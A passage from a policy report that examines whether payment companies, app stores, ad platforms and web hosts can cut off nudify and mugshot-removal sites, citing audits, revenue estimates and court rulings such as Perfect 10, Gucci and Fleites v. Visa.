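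The evidence on removal fees in 2026 is poor, and most of it comes from companies with something to sell. Discoverability's *How to Remove Your Mugshot from Google* says that some mugshot sites charge between $100 and $500 or more, while others changed their business after legal crackdowns but still work in a grey area. Discoverability sells help with search results, so it gains if readers think the problem is serious. But its advice not to pay the sites is sound, and its price range is close to what Segal found in 2013.

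Other businesses charge much more to get the photos taken down. National Security Law Firm's *How to Remove Your Mugshot from Mugshot Websites* offers to get a single listing removed for a flat $3,000, refundable if the firm fails within six months. The firm works for the victim, so this is not extortion, but the person in the photo still pays about eight times what Mugshots.com used to charge, which is a strange result for laws meant to spare people the cost.

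A similar trade has grown up around sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish someone's intimate pictures unless they pay. In October 2026 a court temporarily halted the business of Digital Forensics, a company that sold help to victims. FTC (2026) accuses the company of misleading victims into believing that it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. It does not accuse the company of making threats itself, but the customers, like those of the pay-for-removal sites, are frightened people who will pay to get rid of a picture.

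### Which measures worked

Legal action against identified owners closed individual sites. A federal court order closed MyEx, and a settlement closed Joomsef.net. The order and the settlement both covered the site itself as well as the money. UGotPosted and Is Anybody Down were already offline when the authorities finished their cases against the owners. Mugshots.com stayed up after its owners' arrest, probably because no order required the archive's removal.

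No measure ended the practice. Mugshots.com kept charging fees despite the card companies' promises, and most state bans had no one to enforce them. The best evidence that the trade shrank is BustedMugshots, whose owner gave up removal fees. The company was in the middle of the Ohio lawsuit when Google demoted the sites and the card companies withdrew, and it had agreed to stop charging by the time the case settled 12 weeks later. Any one of these pressures might have been enough, or it might have taken all three. Several states were also passing laws that year.

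It might still be possible to measure the effect of the state bans. The Mugshots.com investigators had three years of payment records with billing addresses. Missouri banned removal fees in August 2014 and California in January 2015, while other states had no ban. The site had the same owners, search ranking and banks in every state, so if payments from Missouri fell after August 2014 and payments from neighbouring states did not, the ban would be the likely reason.

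The same method can't separate the effect of the card cut-off from that of Google's change, because both reached every state within a few days. The sites' visitor logs might help. Google demoted the pages but Bing did not, so in November 2013 the card cut-off affected people who found a photo through either search engine, while the demotion affected only those who used Google. If payments from Bing's users stayed steady while payments from Google's users fell sharply, the drop was due to Google's change and not the card cut-off.

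## Whether payments to nudify sites can be cut off

Mugshots.com collected removal fees for three years after the card companies promised to stop handling them. Nudify sites sell to willing customers and accept many forms of payment besides cards. Gibson and colleagues recorded the payment options on the 20 sites they studied. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue scanned 181 sites with software in March 2026, then followed the payment steps by hand on 28 of the busier ones. Neither team bought anything, so they can describe the checkout pages but can't name the banks that receive the money.

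### At the checkout

On the sites the Institute surveyed, an image usually cost between 10 and 50 cents. Typical offers ranged from 500 credits for $9.99 to a year of unlimited use for $199.99, and most monthly subscriptions cost $9.99 to $19.99. Gibson and colleagues found that images on the cheapest plans cost an average of 31 cents, and one site charged $60 for a thousand images, or 6 cents each. Sites benefit from selling credits in bundles because a payment processor's fixed fee would take most of a 31-cent sale.

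Many of the checkout pages look like those of an ordinary online shop, with familiar names on them.

| Payment method | Institute: sites out of 181 that mention it | Gibson: sites out of 20 that offer it |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 39 | Not reported |
| Stripe | 27 | Not reported |
| Cryptocurrency | 24 | 17 |
| PayPal | 20 | 8 |
| Visa or Mastercard | 19 and 14 | 7 |

The two columns differ so much partly because the Institute's software counted names on web pages, while Gibson's team read each site. The software missed cryptocurrency whenever a site showed a wallet address only at checkout. The Institute's list also includes face-swap tools and photo editors that will undress people but have other uses, and these are more likely to have real card accounts.

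A payment company's name on a site is weak evidence that the site can take payments through that company, because a seller may show a Visa logo to make customers feel safe. Stripe's name appeared in the text of 25 sites, but the software found Stripe's code on only two. The Institute did not check whether the sites could take these payments, and it found no sign that the payment companies knew about the sites.

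Gibson and colleagues found better evidence of what sellers and customers want. Five of their 20 sites took only cryptocurrency, so a nudify site can evidently operate without cards. Four others gave customers 10% to 20% off for paying in cryptocurrency. They wouldn't need to offer the discount if customers already preferred cryptocurrency, so many buyers must still want to pay by card. These sellers must also expect card payments to cost them more than the discount, counting high-risk fees, money held back and the chance of losing the merchant account.

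### Card forms that buy cryptocurrency

Some sellers still take card payments without a card account. The Institute's researchers traced payments by hand and found card options that ran through cryptocurrency companies. Typically, a customer who wants $10 of credits clicks "pay by card" and enters his card number on a page run by one of these companies. The company charges him, converts the money into cryptocurrency and sends it to the seller's wallet. The nudify site then adds the credits. The customer may not notice that he has bought cryptocurrency.

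The safeguards on card payments then apply to the cryptocurrency business instead of the seller. The customer's bank sees a purchase from that business, which may be legitimate. If the customer disputes the charge, the cryptocurrency business loses the money and the seller keeps it. No acquirer holds back part of the seller's revenue, and the seller can't end up on Mastercard's list of dropped merchants because it was never a card merchant.

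The invented nudify site could survive a card cut-off if it kept a little under 30% of its sales. It should keep far more than that with a form that accepts customers' cards as before. Even if the cryptocurrency company took an extra 5% of every sale, the site would break even on about 31% of its old sales.

Some companies on this payment route can still refuse a seller. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025), an investigation with the researcher Santiago Lakatos for the publication Indicator, found that some nudify sites take card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo and Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech. Coinbase and Mercuryo sell cryptocurrency to the public, and both need banks and card networks to keep dealing with them.

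Such a company could refuse to send money to a nudify seller if it knew which wallet belonged to the seller. A list of wallets wouldn't help much, because several of the processors the Institute found create a new address for every payment. But the processor has to know whose account to credit, so it is in roughly the same position as an acquirer. The most important unknown is how quickly a seller can replace that processor. Banks were a weak point for spam sellers because they were slow to replace, but neither study measured replacement time for these companies.

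### Telegram Stars and personal accounts

Telegram has its own currency, Stars, for payments inside its app. A user buys Stars through Apple's App Store or Google Play, which charge the card already on his phone, and spends them on a bot. The bot's owner can exchange the Stars for cryptocurrency. At least four of the Institute's 28 sites accepted Stars, and many nudify bots on Telegram take only Stars or other payments inside the app. Prices on Telegram start at about $1.

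The user's bank sees a payment to Apple or Google. Apple and Google see a purchase of Stars, which people also spend on ordinary things. Both companies ban nudify apps from their stores, but neither can tell which bot receives the money. Telegram can tell, and it could refuse to pay nudify bots. The Institute cites a 2024 WIRED investigation which found that Telegram seemed to remove such bots only after journalists reported them, and that new ones soon replaced them. Apple and Google could threaten to stop selling Stars, but Telegram might reasonably doubt the threat, because carrying it out would hurt everyone who uses Stars.

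One site with more than a million visitors a month accepts 12 cryptocurrencies, and it takes ordinary currency through people it calls dealers. The customer sends money to a dealer's personal account on Venmo, Cash App, Zelle or Revolut, and the dealer passes it on, presumably after taking a cut. The site recruits dealers through a public Google form, promising $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

A payment app can close a dealer's account, but the site can replace him with anyone who has a phone. However, a dealer who keeps 10% has to take in $10,000 to $50,000 a month to earn the advertised $1,000 to $5,000, which means 1,000 to 5,000 payments of $10 from strangers. Few personal accounts show that pattern, so a payment app could use it to find dealers without knowing anything about nudify sites.

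Sellers also pay their promoters outside the banking system. The service that claims to have paid affiliates more than $2.6 million pays them weekly in USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Closing its card accounts would not stop those payments as long as its non-card sales covered them.

### How much money there is

Mantzarlis and Lakatos put the turnover of nudify websites at up to $36 million a year and believe theirs is the first such estimate. They reviewed 85 sites by hand and took further data from outside services. Outsiders don't have the sellers' accounts, so they have to estimate turnover by multiplying the number of visitors by the share who buy and by what each buyer spends. Traffic services give a rough figure for visitors and the sites publish their prices, but the share who buy is mostly a guess.

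The revenue estimate depends heavily on the guess about how many visitors pay and how much they spend. The Institute's 181 sites averaged 40.1 million visitors a month in total. If 0.2% of them each spend $10 that month, the sites take in about $9.6 million a year. If 2% each spend $20, they take in about $192 million, or 20 times as much. Neither assumption is absurd. The visitor count is uncertain too, because it comes from a statistical model, was missing for 21 sites, and counts someone who visits four sites as four visitors.

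It therefore matters that Indicator's estimate is "up to" $36 million. Ding and colleagues cite it as "over" $36 million, which presents a maximum as a minimum. The estimate also covers only websites. Phone apps are a separate business, for which the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, counted $117 million in revenue.

The rough estimate of $36 million a year averages about $35,000 a month for each of the 85 sites, not far above the $29,400 at which the hypothetical site breaks even. But revenue is surely uneven, since the busiest site in the Institute's survey had more than nine million visitors a month, over a fifth of the total. A cut-off would probably close small sites first, and their customers could move to the large ones, which can afford to use dealers and accept a dozen cryptocurrencies.

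### The comparison with spam

The case for cutting off payments to nudify sites relies heavily on a finding by Levchenko and colleagues that 13 banks handled every traceable spam purchase in 2010. Gibson and colleagues cite this research as a precedent and write that identifying three banks halted a spam network. That overstates what happened, because Levchenko and colleagues closed no accounts.

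Some of the argument carries over to nudify sites. The sellers are trying to make money. All 20 sites in the Gibson study charged for their features. A real card account is probably still slow and expensive to replace, because the same banks and card networks run the same checks. A large payment company also loses almost no money by refusing a nudify site.

The claim that sellers depend on a few companies to collect money does not apply to nudify sites, at least not in the form it took in 2010. Spam sellers needed a bank that would accept them as merchants. A nudify seller can use a bank, a cryptocurrency processor, Telegram or a stranger's Venmo account, and some use several at once. Most card-to-cryptocurrency payments may pass through three or four companies, in which case the claim would still apply, but checkout pages don't show whether they do.

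Test purchases would settle whether payments to nudify sites can be cut off. These sites are unusually easy to test because credits are prepaid, so a tester can buy them without uploading anyone's photograph. Buying $10 of credits from each of the 181 sites would cost $1,810. The Institute decided against paying because it would not send money to the sellers, which is a fair objection for a research group. A card network or a regulator could accept that small a payment to learn which companies to call. The tester would need a bank's help to see who received each payment, as the spam researchers did, and would have to repeat the purchases every month or so because sellers move.

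### What makes a payment company liable

Payment companies may refuse to serve a nudify seller whenever they like. Making them pay damages for serving one is much harder, and American courts have disagreed about when such companies should be liable.

In Perfect 10 v. Visa (Ninth Circuit, 2007), a publisher of nude photographs complained that websites were selling stolen copies. It had repeatedly sent Visa, MasterCard and others notices naming the sites, but they kept processing the payments. Copyright law can hold a company responsible for someone else's copying if the company knew about the copying and materially contributed to it, or if it had the right and ability to control the copying and profited directly from it.

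Perfect 10 lost both claims, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that card payments made the copying more profitable, but held that the card companies had not contributed to the infringement itself, because the websites could copy and display the photographs without being paid. The companies could put financial pressure on a website by refusing to process its payments, but they could not remove pictures from it, so the majority found that they did not control the infringement either. Judge Alex Kozinski dissented because he thought that a company that processes the payment in an unlawful sale takes part in the sale.

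Gucci v. Frontline, a 2010 ruling by a New York federal court, went the other way. Gucci sued the processor and the bank that handled card payments for a website selling fake Gucci bags, along with the broker that had arranged the site's card account. Gucci alleged that the broker sought out high-risk merchants and knew this one sold replicas. It also alleged that the processor and the bank knew what the site sold because they had reviewed it and handled disputes from its customers.

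The judge let the case proceed, ruling only that Gucci's allegations were enough to go forward. He distinguished it from Perfect 10, where the unlawful act was copying photographs, which needs no payment. Here the unlawful act was selling fake handbags online, and the shop depended on card payments to do it. Companies that knew about the sales and could stop them by refusing the payments might therefore be liable.

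### Visa and Pornhub

The most important current case began in 2021, when Serena Fleites sued Visa and MindGeek, the owner of Pornhub, over a sexual video of her as a child. In 2022 Judge Cormac Carney refused to release Visa from the case. According to VICE, he reasoned that the harm was foreseeable if Visa kept its network open "despite knowledge of MindGeek's monetization of child porn". But he wrote that Fleites had no basis for claiming that Visa took part directly in the trafficking, and told her to restate one of her conspiracy claims. Visa called the ruling disappointing and said it mischaracterised the company's role.

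Within days, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling card payments for TrafficJunky, the company that sold advertising on Pornhub. The lawsuit thus affected MindGeek's income before any court had found Visa liable.

In September 2025 Judge Wesley Hsu, who had taken over the case, dismissed every claim against Visa. According to Buchalter's *Fleites v. Visa Inc* (2025), a law firm's summary, Visa argued that it had supplied standard payment processing, which did not amount to joining in the trafficking, agreeing to it or intending it. Hsu let the plaintiffs revise their claims, and in July 2026 he ruled that Visa must face the new version. McGrady (2026) wrote in *Court*, an article in the adult-industry publication AVN, that the allegations now covered Pornhub and other sites of MindGeek, which has renamed itself Aylo.

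The plaintiffs had added an allegation that Visa agreed with MindGeek to make illegal material less visible, and that Visa and its banks sometimes suggested different wording for it. Riverfront Times quotes Hsu's reason for keeping the conspiracy claim: "Visa singled out a particular merchant and provided business advice". Payments Dive reports that he permanently dismissed a civil conspiracy claim in the same ruling. The surviving claim is probably the separate claim of conspiracy under the federal trafficking law, since the Daily Journal's *Visa loses bid to sanction plaintiffs' lawyers in Pornhub trafficking suits* (2026) says that trafficking and unfair-competition claims are going ahead.

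Hsu released a group of hedge funds that had lent money to MindGeek, according to Law360's *Visa Can't Escape Claims It Helped Monetize Child Porn*. On 22 July he refused Visa's request to punish the plaintiffs' lawyers over their allegations. Five years after Fleites sued, Visa is still disputing whether the case should go ahead, and it is a defendant in 14 related cases. Pornhub's owners have agreed to pay $120 million to settle class actions in California and Alabama. A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in November 2026, according to Law360's *Pornhub Gets Initial Nod For $120M Child Content Class Deal*.

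### How much knowledge and control

The plaintiffs' allegations in these cases differ in a useful way.

| Ruling | What the payment company allegedly knew | What it allegedly did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect 10, 2007 | Which sites sold stolen photos | Ordinary processing | Not liable |
| Gucci, 2010 | That the merchant sold fakes | Found the account, or processed sales that depended on cards | Case continued |
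| Fleites, 2022 | That MindGeek profited from child abuse | Kept its network open | Case continued in part |
| Fleites, 2025 | Much the same | Ordinary processing | Claims dismissed |
| Fleites, 2026 | Much the same | Advised this merchant on avoiding scrutiny | Case continued in part |

Knowing in general that some customers break the law has not been enough in any of these cases. The payment company must know about the particular merchant, and its connection to the wrong must go beyond routine processing, either because the payment is an essential part of the unlawful act, as in the Gucci handbag case, or because the company did the merchant a special favour. Carney's 2022 ruling required less, but it did not stand when Hsu reconsidered the case.

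Whether a payment company is liable for serving a nudify site may depend on what the law forbids. If the crime is making or sharing the image, the site resembles the ones in Perfect 10, because the image can exist without a payment, as the free trials on many sites show. If the crime is running the nudify service, as under Minnesota's law of May 2026, the site is more like the handbag shop, because a business that sells images can't make a sale without collecting payment. State legislators who want payment companies to be liable would therefore do well to ban the sale.

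The case against Visa is much weaker when customers use their cards to buy cryptocurrency and then pay the seller with it, because Visa has processed only a lawful purchase from a lawful company. A better defendant would be the business that connects nudify sellers to card payments, particularly one that seeks them out, as the broker in the Gucci case allegedly sought out replica sellers. Victims or a charity could strengthen such a case by sending that business a dated list of sites with evidence of what they sell, so that it could hardly claim not to know.

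Hsu's ruling may also discourage payment companies from trying to fix problems with their merchants. Visa won when the plaintiffs described it as a passive processor and lost when they described it as an adviser. A company that ignores its merchants may thus be safer in court than one that examines them closely, finds a problem and tries to fix it, though dropping the merchant is safer than either.

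In Britain, the Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, ask a court to order a payment company to stop serving a site that breaks its duties under the Act. Ofcom doesn't have to show that the payment company did anything wrong. A judge looks at the evidence first, which meets part of the civil-liberties objection to cut-offs. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue doubts whether these orders would reach cryptocurrency companies, which now handle many of the payments.

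### What the attorneys general asked for

In an August 2025 letter, 47 attorneys general asked the payment companies to deny service to any nudify seller they learn of and to search for others. No American court has required that much. The attorneys general noted that these sellers show the companies' logos on their pages, and they cited as precedents Mastercard's withdrawal from Pornhub in 2020 and a card processor's withdrawal from Civitai in 2025.

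Mastercard gave the only public answer that Payments Dive reported. A spokesperson said the company had "zero tolerance for unlawful activity on our network" and investigated specific cases that it saw or heard about. This promise to act on reports falls well short of the search that the attorneys general had asked for. It also depends on whether a seller breaks the law, which is unclear in most states, or Mastercard's own rules. Florida's attorney general was one of six who did not sign, but a spokesperson for the office said that more needed to be done.

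Traffic to the largest sites did not fall in the following weeks. Indicator (2025) counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading nudify sites in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One of them, Clothoff, had 1.98 million, over twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. The companies may still have acted, since two months is a short time and a site that has just lost its card account still gets visitors. But if the letter had led to a serious campaign against these sites, some sign of it should have appeared by then.

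### Pornhub, December 2020

Both payment cut-offs that the letter cites as precedents had an effect. On 4 December 2020 Nicholas Kristof of The New York Times published a column about children whose abuse appeared in Pornhub videos. Six days later Mastercard ended card payments on the site and Visa suspended them. On 14 December Pornhub took down every video from an uploader whose identity it had not checked. Its library fell from more than 13 million videos to fewer than 5 million.

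The Pornhub cut-off changed more, and faster, than any cut-off against mugshot sites or pharmacies. The card companies were only partly responsible, since Pornhub had already announced on 8 December that only verified users could upload in future. But it removed the old videos only after the card companies had cut it off. PayPal had stopped paying Pornhub's performers a year earlier, and nothing comparable followed. The change seems to have required both big card networks to act together while the story was in the news.

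The cut-off did not end Pornhub's profits. Most visitors watch for free, and advertisers could still pay by card until Visa and Mastercard dropped the ad seller TrafficJunky in 2022. Paying subscribers could switch to cryptocurrency. Performers who sold their own lawful videos lost their card customers. Pornhub removed millions of videos, but it is impossible to know how many showed abuse or how many of those had copies on other sites.

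Mastercard then adopted a general rule in response, which took effect in October 2021. A bank that serves an adult site must make sure the site checks the age and identity of everyone shown, reviews material before publishing it and deals with complaints within seven working days. This rule may matter more for nudify tools than the cut-off. Gibson and colleagues suggest similar checks for any service that claims to undress only consenting people, and none of the 20 sites they studied made them. If Mastercard's banks applied the standard to generated images of real people, none of those sites would pass, and Mastercard would not have to decide whether selling the software is a crime.

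### Civitai, May 2025

Civitai sells credits that its users spend on making images. 404 Media reported that its card processor dropped it in May 2025 for allowing sexually explicit AI images. Civitai stayed online and turned to other payment methods, including cryptocurrency. It also banned AI models of real people that month.

It is hard to know how much the processor contributed to the ban, because President Trump signed the Take It Down Act that month, which gave Civitai a separate reason to remove these models. The ban did not immediately restore Civitai's card account, because the processor had objected to explicit images in general and Civitai still allowed explicit images of invented people.

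Whatever its cause, the ban shows that payment pressure can affect people who earn nothing. The makers of the "Celebrity" models had almost no income from them, so no bank could have discouraged them directly. But the site that hosted their files had to pay for computers and staff, so it could not ignore its payment processor. The effect was incomplete, because users moved copies to Hugging Face.

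Pornhub and Civitai also had a lawful business to protect, and each gave up part of what it offered to keep the rest. A site that only undresses women can't do that, because obeying a rule on consent would lose it nearly all its customers. It will try another processor or cryptocurrency first. The threat of losing card payments should work better on the photo editors and face-swap apps in the Institute's survey that also undress people. Most of their customers want something else, so their owners can remove that one feature and keep their card accounts.

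## Whether app stores, ad platforms and web hosts can shut nudify tools out

A nudify seller who can still collect money also needs other companies to reach customers and keep his service running. App stores list his product and keep part of the price. Advertising platforms charge him to promote it, and web hosts and domain registrars keep his site online, often for a few dollars. Many of these companies already have rules against nudify tools, and during 2026 several groups checked how well the companies enforce those rules.

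### Three audits of the app stores

Google bans apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a joke. Until October 2026, Apple had no rule that named such apps, but it banned "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and anything "just plain creepy". The Tech Transparency Project tested both stores three times in 2026. Each time, its researchers searched for apps, uploaded AI-generated photos of fictional women, and tried to get the apps to undress the women.

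In January, the Tech Transparency Project published *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, for which it searched for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tried more apps from a list that CNBC had shared. In April, it published *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, for which it tested the top ten results for seven search terms. In October, it published *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), for which its researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tested the top 15 results for 14 terms.

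| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps found | 47 on Apple, 55 on Google | 18 on Apple, 20 on Google | 135 across both stores |
| Downloads to date | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Revenue to date | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
| Apps removed | Apple 28, Google 31 | Apple 15, Google 7 | Apple 25, Google 6 |

The January listings came to 64 different apps, 38 of them in both stores. By October the number of apps had roughly doubled, but their combined revenue was 33 times as large, which is more than the trade can have grown in nine months.

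All three audits used nearly the same standard for a nudify app, counting apps that would put a woman into a bikini as well as apps that showed her naked, but the search terms changed. By the autumn both stores had blocked "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", so the researchers found their apps through terms such as "AI photo editor", "AI video generator" and "AI try on". People who search for "AI photo editor" usually want a photo editor, but the researchers counted any app that failed the test, along with all its revenue, whatever most of its customers use it for.

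The January and April apps had earned at most $239 million between them, the total if no app was in both audits. That is about 6% of the $3.9 billion, so nearly all the rest probably came from apps that the earlier, narrower searches had missed. The 5.5 billion downloads, two for every three people alive, also suggest that some were very popular general apps. According to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026), the audit did not specify how many of the 135 could produce full nudity, and Apple objected to the label for some editing apps.

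It is unclear how much of the $3.9 billion, if any, came from Grok. The April audit left Grok out because its iPhone and Android versions refused to undress the test photos, although a smaller app running on the same company's model did undress them. In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, Sherman (2026), who runs campaigns for the women's group UltraViolet, names Grok as one of the apps behind the $3.9 billion and describes that sum as Apple's and Google's own revenue. It is the apps' revenue, on which the stores take a commission of up to 30%.

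If customers paid $117 million for the January apps, the two stores kept at most about $35 million over the apps' lifetimes. Apple alone takes in more than that in an hour, so the commission on nudify apps is a weak motive for tolerating them. The commission on all 135 October apps could be more than $1 billion, but most of that probably comes from people editing ordinary photos. A store that removed every editor capable of undressing someone would lose a lot of lawful business. The stores also sell advertising. In April, the top result for three of the Apple searches was an ad for a nudify app, and Google showed a row of sponsored apps, one with a template called "AI remove clothes". 404 Media found Google promoting such apps in search results as early as 2024.

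### Removal, repair and disguise

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudify apps in both stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches returned none. Its researchers concluded that both stores had acted. But a search may come up empty because the store has blocked the word rather than removed the apps, and Google has said that it both restricted search terms and suspended apps. Blocking a word helps somewhat, because a teenager who types "undress" and finds nothing may give up, but it doesn't stop a user who already knows the name of an app, perhaps from an ad.

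In July, David Chiu of San Francisco wrote to both companies, demanding that Apple remove eight specific apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026). Apple then removed several, as Pal (2026) reported in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*. Usually that year, an outsider tested the apps and sent a list to the store, which removed some of them.

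Some apps changed instead of disappearing. In January, DreamFace, a video app that had earned about $1 million, removed a woman's clothes in a test photo. When the Tech Transparency Project repeated the test for its April audit, DreamFace no longer produced nudity, though it still put the woman in a bikini. Two other apps, RemakeFace and Collart, had made the same change. The Polish developer of a dress-up app had released a fix while the January researchers were still collecting comments. Nobody had fined any of these developers, but they gave up one feature to keep selling the rest, as Pornhub and Civitai did.

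Edited pictures that show women in bikinis are harder to judge. Google's rules forbid apps that "degrade or objectify people", and the researchers think these pictures break that rule. Kindroid, a chatbot app that will produce them, replied that swimwear is not sexual content. Google investigated another app, Reface, after the January audit and found that it complied with the rules, according to Reface's lawyer. Whether a picture counts as sexual content may not matter much to a schoolgirl whose classmates pass it round, but a store needs some way to distinguish a nudify tool from a clothes shop's virtual fitting room.

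Other sellers submit the app for review as a photo editor and reveal the undressing tool after approval, in an update or behind a paywall. Apple calls this "bait-and-switch". The image model usually runs on the developer's own server, so the developer can change what it produces without sending the store a new version.

On 16 October 2026 Apple changed its rules to ban apps that generate nonconsensual intimate imagery and tightened its ban on hidden features, as Mendes (2026) reported in *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*. The change came three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked Apple to comment on its findings. Sherman calls the new rule close to empty talk, since Apple's existing rules already covered these apps. An explicit rule helps a little, because a developer can no longer argue that whether an app is "creepy" is a matter of taste.

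About two weeks later Wired reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites that looked like ordinary tools and revealed a deepfake interface after installation. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited. Apple removed 19 apps that, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (2026), were designed to evade its review. The total of more than 400 includes websites, which no app store could remove, so the 19 may be a large or small share of what Apple was hosting.

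Removal also doesn't disable apps that people have already installed. Those that the stores took down during the October audit kept working on the researchers' phones. Teenagers can pay for the apps without a bank card. The researchers bought paid features with gift cards, and the linked parent accounts received no alert. Apple told them that those purchases should have required a parent's approval and that it was investigating.

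Parental controls made little difference on Google's store, where the restricted account could get 51 nudify apps and the unrestricted one 47. On Apple's store, they cut the number from 61 to 24. Both stores base age ratings on developers' descriptions, so a seller who describes an app as a harmless editor gets a rating that lets children download it. Fixing that would require a better rating system or a check of what the app does.

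### Nudify ads on Meta

Meta bans ads for nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram. In June 2025, when it sued the owner of the nudify app CrushAI, it announced that it was building new technology to detect these ads. Indicator counted more than 25,000 nudify ads on Meta's platforms in 2025 and at least 11,336 more between February and September 2026. That is about 2,100 a month in 2025 and 1,500 a month in 2026. Both counts are minimums, so the number of ads may not have fallen.

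Meta eventually removed 85.7% of the 2026 ads, but not the other 1,616. By the time Meta removes an ad, the advertiser has usually paid for its views and some of the people who saw it have installed the app. Meta keeps the money. Katie Paul, who directs the Tech Transparency Project, told Indicator that Meta has the technology to stop the ads at upload but would lose revenue by doing so. Meta described the findings as another case of criminals adapting to get round its checks.

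Indicator found that 5,909 of the ads, or 52%, promoted websites or came from publishers that it had already reported to Meta, so that defence doesn't fit them. Meta could have blocked these ads by comparing each new ad with the list it had received, without better software for recognising nudity. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found a similar lapse in 2025, when more than 600 identical ads for nudify tools reached British users between April and July. Once Meta began checking, advertisers could avoid the blocklist by buying new domains, so a smaller share of ads would match it. But Meta also knows who pays for each ad, and payment accounts are harder to replace than domains.

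On 9 September 2026, San Francisco wrote to Meta about 332 ads that the Tech Transparency Project had found on Facebook and Instagram (Chiu, 2026, *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). The ads contained what appeared to be AI-made sexual images of children, some of them altered photographs of real children. The researchers had confirmed that 182 of the ads led to apps that could make people appear nude or put them into sex videos.

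They had reported 129 of the ads to Meta while the ads were still running. Meta took at least a week to review the reports and replied that 73 of the ads broke none of its standards. In some cases it removed one ad and kept an identical one. Chiu told Meta to stop running such ads, asked it to explain how they had passed review, and gave it 28 days to reply. He also asked it to keep known offenders from returning under other accounts and to publish regular checks of whether its systems work.

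### How customers reach the largest sites

Blocking every nudify ad on Meta would barely affect the largest nudify sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue analyzed 161 million visits to the ten busiest sites between December 2025 and February 2026, using estimates from a web traffic measurement company.

| How visitors arrived | Share of visits | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Typed the address or used a bookmark | 52.5% | Domain registrars and hosts |
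| Unpaid search results | 25.0% | Search engines |
| Links on other websites | 16.1% | The sites that carry the links |
| Social media | 3.6% | YouTube, X, Reddit, Meta and others |
| Display ads | 2.7% | Advertising networks |

Facebook and Instagram together sent about 855,000 of those visits, or 0.5%. YouTube sent more than twice as many, partly through videos that offered promotional codes. These figures somewhat understate the traffic that advertising brings, because someone who finds a site through an ad and later types in its address counts as a direct visitor on the return visit. But Indicator found that the biggest services rely mostly on links from adult websites and on repeat customers, while ads on Meta mainly promote smaller sites and apps.

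An effective ban on nudify ads on Meta would mostly make it harder for new sellers to get started, and might spare established ones some competition. Some of the newcomers are frauds. Indicator found ads leading to services that seemed to be after customers' money but never produced the promised pictures.

Search engines have more influence. If they stopped listing the invented nudify site from the earlier examples and it lost 25% of its sales, its monthly profit would fall from $60,000 to $38,750. If it also lost the 16% of sales that came through links on other sites, it would still make about $25,000 a month. Search engines can affect some of those links too, because the Institute found that articles listing nudify tools ranked high on every search engine it tried. Even so, no company that only sends visitors to the site could cut its sales by the 71% needed to end its profit.

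### Hosts and domain names

A host or registrar can do more damage. If a site loses its domain name, bookmarks, search results and promoters' links all stop working at once. The invented site would have to be unreachable for about 21 days of a 30-day month before it lost money. An operator with a spare domain and a Telegram channel to announce it can probably recover much sooner, but rebuilding the search ranking and replacing promoters' links takes longer than restoring the site itself.

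These services are also concentrated among a few providers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue describes the infrastructure behind the 181 nudify domains it studied as highly concentrated. The most detailed figures come from *The Backbone of Abuse* (2026), Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale's study of websites that publish sexual deepfakes. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) gives its main results. The researchers checked 400 web addresses in February and March 2026 and found 88 sites with sexual deepfakes, 38 of which published nothing else.

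Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between websites and their visitors, appeared most often. Across the 38 dedicated sites, the researchers' software detected a hosting company 43 times and a DNS service, which directs a typed address to the right machine, 39 times. Cloudflare accounted for 33 of the hosting detections and 34 of the DNS detections. Google had supplied security certificates to 31 of the sites. Namecheap, a registrar, had sold 27 of the 88 domain names.

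These numbers don't carry over directly to nudify tools, because the study covers sites that show finished pictures, mostly of celebrities. Its figure for Cloudflare's share of hosting is probably also too high. Cloudflare passes pages from a site's server to visitors and hides the server's location, so the software may identify Cloudflare as the host when another company stores the site. If Cloudflare dropped a site, the site would usually stay online, but investigators could find the real host and attackers could flood it with traffic more easily.

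Concentration matters less if the service is easy to replace. Google's certificates have free substitutes, and there are hundreds of registrars. Nudify sellers can replace a domain as cheaply as the spam sellers could. The hosts' great advantage is that they can act when payment companies can't, since a site that takes only cryptocurrency still needs a domain name.

There is some precedent for such refusals. In 2024 Wired found that 16 nudify sites let users sign in with their Google accounts. After its reporters asked about the sites, Discord and Apple closed developer accounts connected with some of them. The sites could presumably have gone back to email and password logins.

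### Section 230 and a store that takes a commission

American law gives most of these companies little reason to act sooner. Section 230 protects a store's choice of which apps to list, much as it protected AOL's choice of which messages to remove. Courts have generally held that a service does not lose its protection by earning money from the content, so Apple's commission of up to 30% does not by itself make it responsible for an app.

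Lawsuits about the sale itself have done better. In HomeAway v. Santa Monica (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld a city rule that stopped rental websites from taking bookings for unregistered homes. Section 230 did not block the rule because it applied only to bookings and left the websites free to publish any listing. In 2025 Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, used similar reasoning when customers sued Apple, Google and Meta over casino-style games. The companies had processed purchases of virtual chips and kept a commission. Davila let the case continue because the claims concerned payments, not publishing.

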